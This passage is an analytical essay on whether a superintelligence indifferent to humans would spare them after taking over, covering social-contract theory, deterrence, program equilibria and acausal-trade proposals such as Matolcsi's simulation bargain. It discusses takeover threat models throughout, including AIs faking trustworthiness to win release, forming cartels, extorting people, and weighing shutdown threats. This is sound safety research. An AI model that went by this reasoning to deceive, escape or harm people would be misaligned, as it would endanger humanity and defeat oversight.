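Equality also leads to war in Hobbes's account. He names gain, safety and reputation as three causes of quarrel. People who fear one another have reason to strike first, and a man who wants to be safe will try to master others until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him". A superintelligence that had reached that point would lack a main motive for peace, but it would also have no further reason to attack for safety. It could still attack for gain if it wanted something that people had.

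A century later, David Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and "our compassion and kindness" would be the only check on us. In his view, people observe rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and rules protecting these creatures would be of no use to the strong.

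Humans are the strong party in Hume's thought experiment, but a superintelligence would put them in the position of the weak creatures. If it were indifferent to them, compassion would not restrain it. Compassion can fail even among humans. Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine themselves in the strong party's position, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He also thought that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women could commonly break up the men's alliance. Weak people can sometimes gain by dividing the strong, but they could not do this against a single agent.

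David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. Margaret Moore quotes his claim that morality is a "rational constraint" that follows from premises with no moral content. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that when people each pursue their own interest directly, they often all end up worse off than they could have been, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They would do better to become people who keep fair agreements, because others who can recognize such people will want to deal with them.

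Gauthier did not allow the parties to bargain from a position gained by force. Each party's baseline is roughly what it would have had without the other. In the earlier example, an agent that could seize humans' resources left them with a share of 1. Under Gauthier's rule, it would have to bargain as if it could not seize them, and humans would get 7.5. But an agent that can make just as much alone has no reason to accept the rule, and one that would make less without people's help has a reason only if they would otherwise refuse to work with it. The agent might also be able to fake a disposition to keep agreements, and so gain people's trust without being restrained.

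Gauthier accepted that his contract excluded anyone who could offer the others nothing, such as animals and the most severely disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts theories like his with those of John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, in which people are committed to justifying their rules to one another. An agent with that commitment would have a reason to include the powerless, but it would no longer be indifferent.

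Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, examines a newer theory of this type by Peter Vanderschraaf, who treats justice as a convention that self-interested agents would choose. Critics say such theories exclude vulnerable people. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* divides this objection into separate claims. One is that these theories cannot protect the vulnerable at all, which a single possible counterexample would refute. Another is that they do not guarantee protection. Defenders have to admit this and argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. A third is that protection is improbable.

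Self-interest can, in theory, protect a powerless person. Suppose two traders each gain 9 a year from the other's cooperation, and each spends 2 a year feeding a man who can do nothing for either of them. If each would stop trading with a partner who let the man starve, both do better to keep feeding him. But if neither expects the other to stop trading over it, letting him starve is equally stable. The arrangement also needs at least two traders who value each other's business, so it offers no protection against a single superintelligence that needs nobody.

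### Whether sparing humans would be cheap

Even if people could not make it worthwhile for a superintelligence to spare them, it might do so because it would lose very little. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and still collect nearly all of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send it to you, because doing so would serve no purpose of his. Some readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, about $100 million by one estimate. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault would pay $77 for something he wanted, and that his wanting it explains the payment much better than his wealth does. Even if Arnault gave away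 his whole fortune at random in gifts of $77, he would make fewer than three billion gifts, and he could spend the money on far more than three billion things.

This is a good answer to the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to protect people. An indifferent agent can use both the Sun and the Earth, so it does not have to choose between them. According to Soares, the question is whether the agent would get more energy from the biosphere than it would use to extract it.

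However, because the gain is so small, even a tiny risk of losing everything would outweigh it. Suppose the agent already has all the sunlight except Earth's share, and values energy in proportion to the amount. If taking Earth's share carried a risk of more than about 4.5 in ten billion of losing everything, the agent would do better to leave Earth alone. People could therefore deter it with far less power than they would need if half of its future income came from Earth. But they might not have even that much power. Christiano thinks that a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

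Christiano estimates that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month, which would matter very little to an agent with no competitors. But during a war between AI systems, a few days could decide which one got most of the resources. He considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

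In the comments on his essay, Barnett makes a different argument, that harming people becomes easier but less important as they lose influence over the world. Most of us have no reason to attack hunter-gatherers, because they can't obstruct our plans. If they ran the world's major governments, we might have reason to oppose them.

In Hobbes's terms, Barnett's argument shows that a much stronger agent would have less reason to attack for safety, but it does not remove the motive of gain. Hunter-gatherers have lost a great deal of land to people who were not afraid of them. Barnett accepts that humans often kill wild animals incidentally, for example by clearing forests. He thinks people would fare better because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up. He also expects AI systems to develop norms against harming weaker agents, since each of them may one day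 be weaker than its successors.

Barnett's critic answers that AI systems could all gain by agreeing to take what humans own. The systems might offer people a settlement, but its terms would get worse as humans became less able to resist, until the offer was a painless death. Barnett replies that AI would make the economy so productive that even people who were extorted could end up better off, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. That is possible while the extortionist has some reason to leave them part of the gains. In Mohseni's model, an indifferent agent loses that reason once humans have no leverage.

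Safety may also remain a motive, since, as Soares points out, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Another commenter doubts that watching them would take much, since even several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what human bodies need. An agent that cared about people at all would then find guarding them an attractive alternative to killing them. An indifferent agent would choose whichever used fewer resources.

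### Restraint by care

Incentives restrain an agent only while harming people would set back its other goals. An agent that cares about people counts the harm itself as a loss, so it may still spare them once they are no longer useful or able to retaliate. This is why Christiano's main argument does not depend on either condition. If the agent gains very little from killing people, even a very weak preference for their survival would stop it.

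He notes that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all humanity) on many unrelated goals, including protecting the environment, avoiding the deaths of strangers, and even respecting gods they doubt exist. He also thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be messy, so it would be surprising if none of them favored the civilization that created it. He adds that an AI could just as easily dislike humans a little.

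Suppose an agent values all the Sun's energy at 1 and human survival at a billionth. Leaving Earth its sunlight would lose the agent 0.45 billionths, so it would spare people. But if keeping Earth livable also delayed its other projects, and that delay lost it a millionth, the same agent would let people die. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point with money. An AI might be willing to pay $1 for your survival, but if it was taking the planet apart, your air, food and shelter would cost much more than that.

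The agent would also have to care about the right thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an optimized imitation instead of preserving the people who exist. He thinks making an AI care a little, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, would be nearly as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Christiano sees much less reason for confidence either way. Mohseni identifies a similar problem with measurement, because an AI that cared about a measurable substitute for human welfare would be less aligned, for bargaining purposes, than it appeared.

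Even a superintelligence that held back out of real affection for people may not satisfy everyone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow compares people who depended on a kind superintelligence to pets. He argues from the republican tradition in political philosophy that freedom requires a sort of equality, and that people who live at the mercy of a superior are enslaved however well it behaves, even if its care saves their lives and makes them comfortable.

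### Satiable and insatiable goals

Whether the agent would lose anything by sparing people depends on whether it ever has enough. Hume argued that rules of property would be pointless if nature gave everyone whatever their "most voracious appetites" could want. Nobody would need to take another person's goods, because equally good ones would be within reach. A superintelligence might be in that situation if its appetites were modest, but not if its goals were insatiable, however large the universe was.

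*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence's goals would probably be insatiable. A diver short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface, but he stops thinking about air once he has enough. If he also wants to improve the world, and can always improve it further, his preferences as a whole are insatiable. An AI with many goals would need only one like this to be insatiable. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could use more resources to make sure the car was red and to build defenses against anyone who might paint it blue.

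The argument assumes that the AI would go on acting for ever smaller gains in certainty. Like Christiano's argument, it also draws on the messiness of the AI's goals. The more unrelated preferences an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them is insatiable, and also that one of them favors people. An agent with both kinds of preference might use almost the whole universe for its own ends and keep a small part habitable.

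Satiable goals make an agent much easier to deter. Suppose an agent is 99.99 percent likely to get everything it wants if it leaves people alone. If it attacks, it will certainly get everything it wants if it wins, but not if it loses. It should attack only if its chance of losing is below 1 in 10,000. An insatiable agent that could double its resources by attacking would accept any chance of losing below one half.

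A satiable agent could still be dangerous. Satisfying it might take the whole solar system, or it might do all its early work on Earth and make the planet uninhabitable before moving on. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an agent with bounded goals would have little reason to harm people who only wanted to consume. But if people also wanted to be able to correct the agent, it would have to care about them enough to accept correction.

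While AI systems are still under human control, developers could make use of satiable preferences. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving a system some of the things it wants that are easy to provide, as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously and the practice doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. Withholding them could needlessly turn a cooperative system into an opponent. This helps only with preferences that are satiable, and Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing AI would remain easygoing, because its easiest option might be to build a tireless successor to do the work.

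### What capability does not remove

However capable an agent is, it cannot use the same matter and energy for two purposes at once. This tradeoff gives it a reason to leave some tasks to people, but also a reason to want their land. Even a far more intelligent agent cannot know everything about rivals it has had no chance to observe, particularly if they hide as well as it searches.

A superintelligent agent also has to control the agents it delegates to, and a successor it builds may have different goals. The economist Joshua Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that this difficulty could stop even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips from seizing everything.

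Gans begins with a "jungle" economy, a model in which any agent can take all the resources of anyone weaker. He assumes that using power takes no resources and that the weak cannot form alliances, which rules out Hobbes's confederacy. If the AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything.

Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. Say humans hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. If overpowering any fraction of them uses up 60 units times that fraction, the AI gains more from each person than it uses. It overpowers everybody and has 40 units left for paperclips. If it instead uses up 80 units times the square of the fraction, the AI stops after the weakest 62.5 percent. It then has about 31 units left, compared with 20 if it overpowered everybody.

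The argument for self-restraint also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI. It would take the paperclip AI's resources and spend everything on becoming stronger still, so there would be no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It is willing to use research AIs, because they cannot seize anything and would refuse to switch on a power-seeker for the same reason it does.

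Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get its resources only through voluntary trade, and so could not make humans worse off. The claim that humans could not be worse off is too strong, because the AI could still outbid people for land and energy.

The more serious reply is that a superintelligence might be better at controlling its delegates than humans are at controlling AI. Perhaps it could give a specialist AI the goal of handing over whatever the specialist seized. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished, so it would keep gathering power. But he accepts that an AI might be able to improve itself without creating a separate agent or changing its goals. His paper does not establish whether that is possible. If it is, his model again predicts that the AI may seize everything.

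The paperclip AI might also take the risk without solving the problem. Suppose it can make 10 million paperclips by trading peacefully, a billion with a loyal specialist, and none with a disloyal one. It should then switch on a specialist whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1 percent. With a potential gain that large, Gans's result therefore holds only if the AI is almost sure of betrayal.

The restraint in the model also wouldn't stop people from building a power-seeking AI themselves. The paperclip AI doesn't build one because it understands that it would lose control, but a government or company that expected to stay in control might build one.

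## Restraint by rivals and by agents it cannot see

Gans's paperclip AI leaves people alone because it fears a stronger AI, not people. Other powerful agents might similarly restrain a superintelligence after humans had lost all leverage over it. These agents could be rivals it dealt with every day or agents so remote that it could only guess whether they existed.

### Law among powerful agents

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether they obey the law. He compares the problem to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices and neighbors who won't rob her, and she has little reason to study their values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, everybody would be in her position. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their property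 in a very rich world if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

Humans would not have to enforce this law themselves. Robots of similar strength would respect one another's property for fear of retaliation, and they might hesitate to rob people if doing so weakened rules that all the robots relied on. Suppose ten equally strong robots own 100 each, and humans own 30 in total. Taking the humans' property and dividing it equally would gain each robot 3, so the robots should leave it alone if taking it adds more than about a 3 percent risk that they will turn on one another and lose everything.

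That added risk might be close to zero, because the agents could agree on a law that protected only those able to fight back. The United States enforced property rights among its citizens while it was taking the Cherokee's land, and the citizens did not conclude that their own property was insecure. A retiree is also safer than her lack of skills suggests because the working people around her expect to grow old, whereas superintelligent agents would not expect to become human.

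It would be harder to exclude humans if there were agents of every strength. The weakest AI might see the others rob people and expect to be next, and the second weakest might then start to worry too. But if even the weakest AI was far stronger than any human, all of them could safely exclude humans.

A commenter on Hanson's essay objects that law would fail if one agent seized central power, so the law must include effective ways to prevent that. Another asks why builders who could make robots value obedience to law would not give them other good values. Hanson could answer that robots need not value the law if somebody is able and willing to punish them for breaking it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that humans could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Its rivals might be able to, but they would need a reason to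 do it on behalf of people.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Powerful AI agents might be able to keep agreements with one another without courts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs for which neither side could do better by submitting a different program.

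The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds this idea in four separate works, the earliest from 1984. With the usual payoffs, two copies of the program get 10 each. A player who instead submitted a program that always defects would get only 1, because the other program would detect the difference and defect too. The players therefore cooperate even though they meet only once and don't care about each other.

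This program is fragile because it defects against any program that differs from it by even a single line. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will find the proof they need and cooperate.

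Another approach uses simulation instead of proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. This takes 20 runs on average. Each program copies the one it simulated, so both players end up cooperating. An opponent that always defected would average a payoff of only 1.7. With three players, however, each run starts nearly two more, so the number of simulations grows exponentially unless the designers find a way to limit it.

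Reading an opponent's code has been less useful in practice than in theory. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing programs was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. More recently, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. Superintelligent agents would presumably do this much better, if they were willing to show each other their real code.

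Humans could not join these agreements directly. A person has no source code to submit, and she could not understand a superintelligence's code well enough to make her choice depend on it. The superintelligence might predict her perfectly, but if she would cooperate whatever it did, it would do better to defect. People could send a program to negotiate for them, provided they could trust it. But the program could offer only what they had, and an agent that neither needed their help nor feared them would lose nothing by refusing the offer.

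Such agreements could even hurt people. In Mohseni's model, agents that competed for human help raised the share that humans received. If two such agents could read each other's code, they could use their ability to keep promises to form a cartel, with each submitting a program that made only a minimal offer as long as the other did the same.

### Why greater capability does not produce cooperation

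Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that cooperation is not a skill that improves as an AI becomes more capable. By cooperation they mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. One agent cannot do this alone, however good it is at solving problems, because the result depends on how the others respond. Their argument counters some people's expectation that a superintelligence would cooperate because it would be clever enough to see that everyone gains from it.

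In one hypothetical case, three competing AI systems reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to secure tables for its users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand seems high. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though every system has done what its designers asked.

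Trivedi and colleagues trace such failures to developers training and testing AI systems on data that does not react. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. The more the system exploits a pattern in their behavior, the more reason they have to change it. A more capable system exploits patterns more thoroughly and can provoke stronger reactions, so added capability may make matters worse.

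Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 test of language models in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played only once. Game theory predicts this for a single prisoner's dilemma, since a better reasoner is more likely to notice that defecting leaves it better off. Even in repeated games, a clever player who expects the others to keep defecting will defect too.

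The argument applies less well to a superintelligence that understands how others will react to it. Trivedi and colleagues are mainly criticizing current methods, and in their extreme case the AI can predict everything except the responses to its own deployment. The argument also requires that those responses matter to the AI. Rivals could adapt in ways that hurt it, whereas people without leverage could change their behavior without affecting it. A superintelligence might therefore learn to cooperate with rivals but not with humans.

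### Rewards from distant civilizations

A superintelligence with no rivals nearby might still have a reason to consider agents it could never meet. In acausal trade, agents that cannot interact still coordinate because each predicts or mirrors the other's choice. Some people hope that a superintelligence would spare humans in such a trade, in return for a reward from a distant civilization.

David Matolcsi gives a detailed version of this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), and traces it to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. Suppose some civilization like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and goes on to control a large part of the universe. The civilization could then run many convincing simulations of societies that are about to build AI, and watch what the AI in each simulation does after it takes over.

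In Matolcsi's proposal, a simulated AI earns ten real planets if it leaves people unharmed and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is simulated, the most it can expect is a computer to run on. An AI that had taken over the real Earth would not know whether it was simulated, so it would also have a reason to spare people.

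If sparing people means giving up only Earth, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing them if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. It should spare them if it puts the chance that it is in a simulation above 1 in 11.

Sparing people might also slow the AI down, because it could expand into space sooner if it turned the whole Earth into a factory. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to a hundred-millionth, in case aliens are expanding toward us. That loss is far more than ten planets, so he suggests the simulators could raise the reward to about a ten-millionth of their resources.

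The AI gains by sparing people only if the probability of the reward multiplied by its size exceeds what the AI loses by sparing them. Suppose it would lose a hundred-millionth of its universe, and a surviving civilization offers a hundred-thousandth of a universe the same size. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a civilization exists and will give the reward, the offer is worth a millionth of a universe, which is 100 times the loss. The AI should accept if the chance is above about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is one in a billion, the survivors could not offer enough even if they gave away everything they had.

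Running more simulations does not avoid this limit. Suppose humans survive in a billionth of all possible worlds and run a trillion simulations in each. An AI that only counted copies of itself would conclude that it was 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world. But an AI that wants paperclips cares about the total across all worlds, and a trillion simulated AIs would have to share whatever the survivors could give. Matolcsi agrees that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that reasons this way. He would still run many, in case the first AI to take over reasoned less carefully.

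### Soares's objections

Two years earlier, Soares had argued against hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which Matolcsi set out to answer. Soares thinks people wrongly expect agents that follow logical decision theories to be friendly. Such an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor filled the opaque one no matter what, and it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

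Soares thinks humans would often be in the rock's position. Suppose a locked-up AI promises people half the universe in exchange for its release. They study its code and decide there is a 50 percent chance that it will keep its promise. That gives them an expected quarter of the universe, so they let it out. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Honesty would benefit it only if people could tell it apart from the treacherous one, and Soares thinks people who could do that could probably build a trustworthy AI instead.

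He also considers a plan to reward the AI with a share of whatever it hands over. If it gives people half the universe and they return 1 percent of the universe, it ends up with 51 percent, when it could have kept 100 percent. He sees no reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for kindness to humans instead of for making corkscrews. He adds that an AI might be able to recognize the real world, for example because it contained far more computing power than a simulation could.

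Matolcsi accepts much of this but thinks it doesn't address his proposal. He asks for one planet instead of half the universe, and the AI's reward comes from worlds in which humans built a good AI without any such bargain. He also doubts that a young AI could recognize a simulation run by a civilization that controlled galaxies and could tamper with the AI's senses.

Readers of Soares's essay disagreed about how unusual an AI's reasoning would have to be for trade to help people. One suggested that an AI might choose as if it did not yet know its own values, and so give human values some weight. Another replied that this would require an extreme form of updateless decision theory, and that two other kinds of trade need weaker assumptions. In the first, the AI cooperates with distant agents because they reason as it does, which requires little more than a willingness to cooperate with its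 psychological twin. In the second, the agents rely on simulating each other.

Neither kind of trade necessarily protects humans. If an AI cooperates with distant agents who reason as it does, it will promote what those agents want. People benefit only if enough of those agents, or the most powerful ones, want humans to survive.

### Whether anyone could afford the reward

Soares and Matolcsi then argued about how many worlds contain survivors with something to trade, mostly in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split history into branches. Someone might give humanity a 20 percent chance of building a good AI only because she doesn't know how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for us, humans may fail in nearly every branch that starts from today. Soares calculated that if success required about 75 coin tosses to come out right, survivors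 who traded everything they owned would struggle to get even one star for the others.

Matolcsi thought ordinary accidents, such as an important researcher falling ill, must change the odds by much more than that. Otherwise, he said, Soares would have little reason to work on AI safety. He pointed out that the survivors' history could also have separated from ours long ago. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they began 50 years earlier, since the tosses could change who was born. But he thought survivors from such a distant branch would have a vast number of doomed civilizations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours.

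Another participant compared the trade to insurance. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI, and each agrees to pay for the others' rescue if it survives. If every AI accepts the payment, people die only if all three planets fail, so the risk to each planet falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. If the planets always fail together, the agreement saves no one. Soares also doubted that competent civilizations would join a pool with incompetent ones, just as nobody wants to share an insurance policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor. The reply was that civilizations would join before they knew whether they were competent.

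Matolcsi then proposed a bet. While they were working out its terms, Soares withdrew one objection, that survivors could not identify the right AIs to compensate. He now accepted that survivors could look for real species about to lose control of an AI. He still thought the buyers were more likely to be aliens who met the AI in space and bought stored copies of human minds. Some might be kind, but others would have purposes of their own, so he expected the result to be strange more often than good.

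Survivors might also break their promise. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult income on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. He later weakened his own commitment, saying that he would support the plan if no serious new objection appeared. Even if the AI thought the survivors had only a 50 percent chance of keeping their word, the offer in the example above would still be worth 50 times what the AI lost.

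A future AI that had destroyed humanity could make a competing offer by running simulations of its own and rewarding young AIs that also destroyed humanity. Matolcsi replies that simulations take few resources but rewards take many, and that humans would probably offer more than such an AI. Humans value Earth far more than an ordinary planet, while an AI that only wants paperclips does not, so survivors could give ten planets in exchange for Earth and still consider the trade worthwhile.

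Even a successful offer would only partly protect people. Matolcsi concedes that an AI in a hurry to take over might use weapons of mass destruction, because a slightly better chance of gaining control of the universe would be worth more to it than the whole reward. It might also scan people's brains, kill them, and revive them later, unless the survivors offered a substantially larger reward for leaving people physically alive.

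### Whether the same reasoning revives the basilisk

The hope that a distant civilization would reward mercy closely resembles Roko's argument. In both cases, someone is supposed to change their behavior because they guess that an unseen agent will reward or punish them for it. Anyone who dismisses Roko's basilisk but takes this hope seriously needs an objection to the basilisk that does not also apply to the hope.

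One such reason is that the basilisk makes a threat, while the survivors offer a reward. An agent can consistently refuse all threats and accept good offers, as Yudkowsky recommended in his first reply to Roko. A common test is whether the agent ends up better off than if the other party had left it alone. An AI that gets ten planets in exchange for one is better off, while a person who must help the basilisk or suffer is not. Matolcsi wants even an uncooperative AI to be glad that the simulators created it, partly so that his offer won't count as a threat.

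The distinction is less clear for an AI that cares mainly about its own survival. Matolcsi suggests giving such an AI at most a 25 percent chance of survival if it harms people, which he considers better for the AI than never having existed. But if somebody creates a million copies of an AI and will probably switch them off unless it obeys, the AI may reasonably regard this as blackmail and ignore the threat.

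The two cases also differ in who has to predict whom. A person who fears the basilisk has to predict a mind far beyond her own from a few sentences in a blog post. A superintelligence would be predicting a civilization descended from people much like those it had just studied, some of whom had written down what they would reward. It would still be guessing, and one commenter pointed out that it would have to make its biggest sacrifices during the takeover, before it was very good at prediction. If its guess did not depend on whether the survivors would really reward it, they would gain nothing by doing so, just as the basilisk would gain nothing by punishing people.

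A causal reasoner would have trouble accepting either argument in full. Once survivors are safe, handing over planets cannot cause an AI in another world to spare anyone, so by backward induction they should keep the planets. By the same reasoning, the basilisk should not carry out its punishment. A simulated AI could have an ordinary causal reason to behave well, since its behavior would bring about its reward, but only if the simulators had some reason to give the reward. They might follow a logical decision theory or simply keep their promises. People often keep promises when they gain nothing by it, but a basilisk with a similar habit of carrying out threats would be dangerous.

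Finally, survivors cannot offer the AI a reward larger than what they own. In the example above, no reward could persuade the AI if the chance of receiving it was below 1 in 100 million. A believer in Roko's basilisk, by contrast, can make up for any tiny probability by imagining a worse punishment. Rival threats may also leave her with no idea whom to obey, while the AI could compare rival offers by their size and likelihood and choose the best.

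Someone can therefore consistently reject the basilisk because people cannot predict it, or because they should refuse threats, and still give some weight to the hope of a reward. But someone who rejects it because nothing done later can change an earlier choice should also expect the survivors to keep their planets, unless the survivors have some other reason to give them up.
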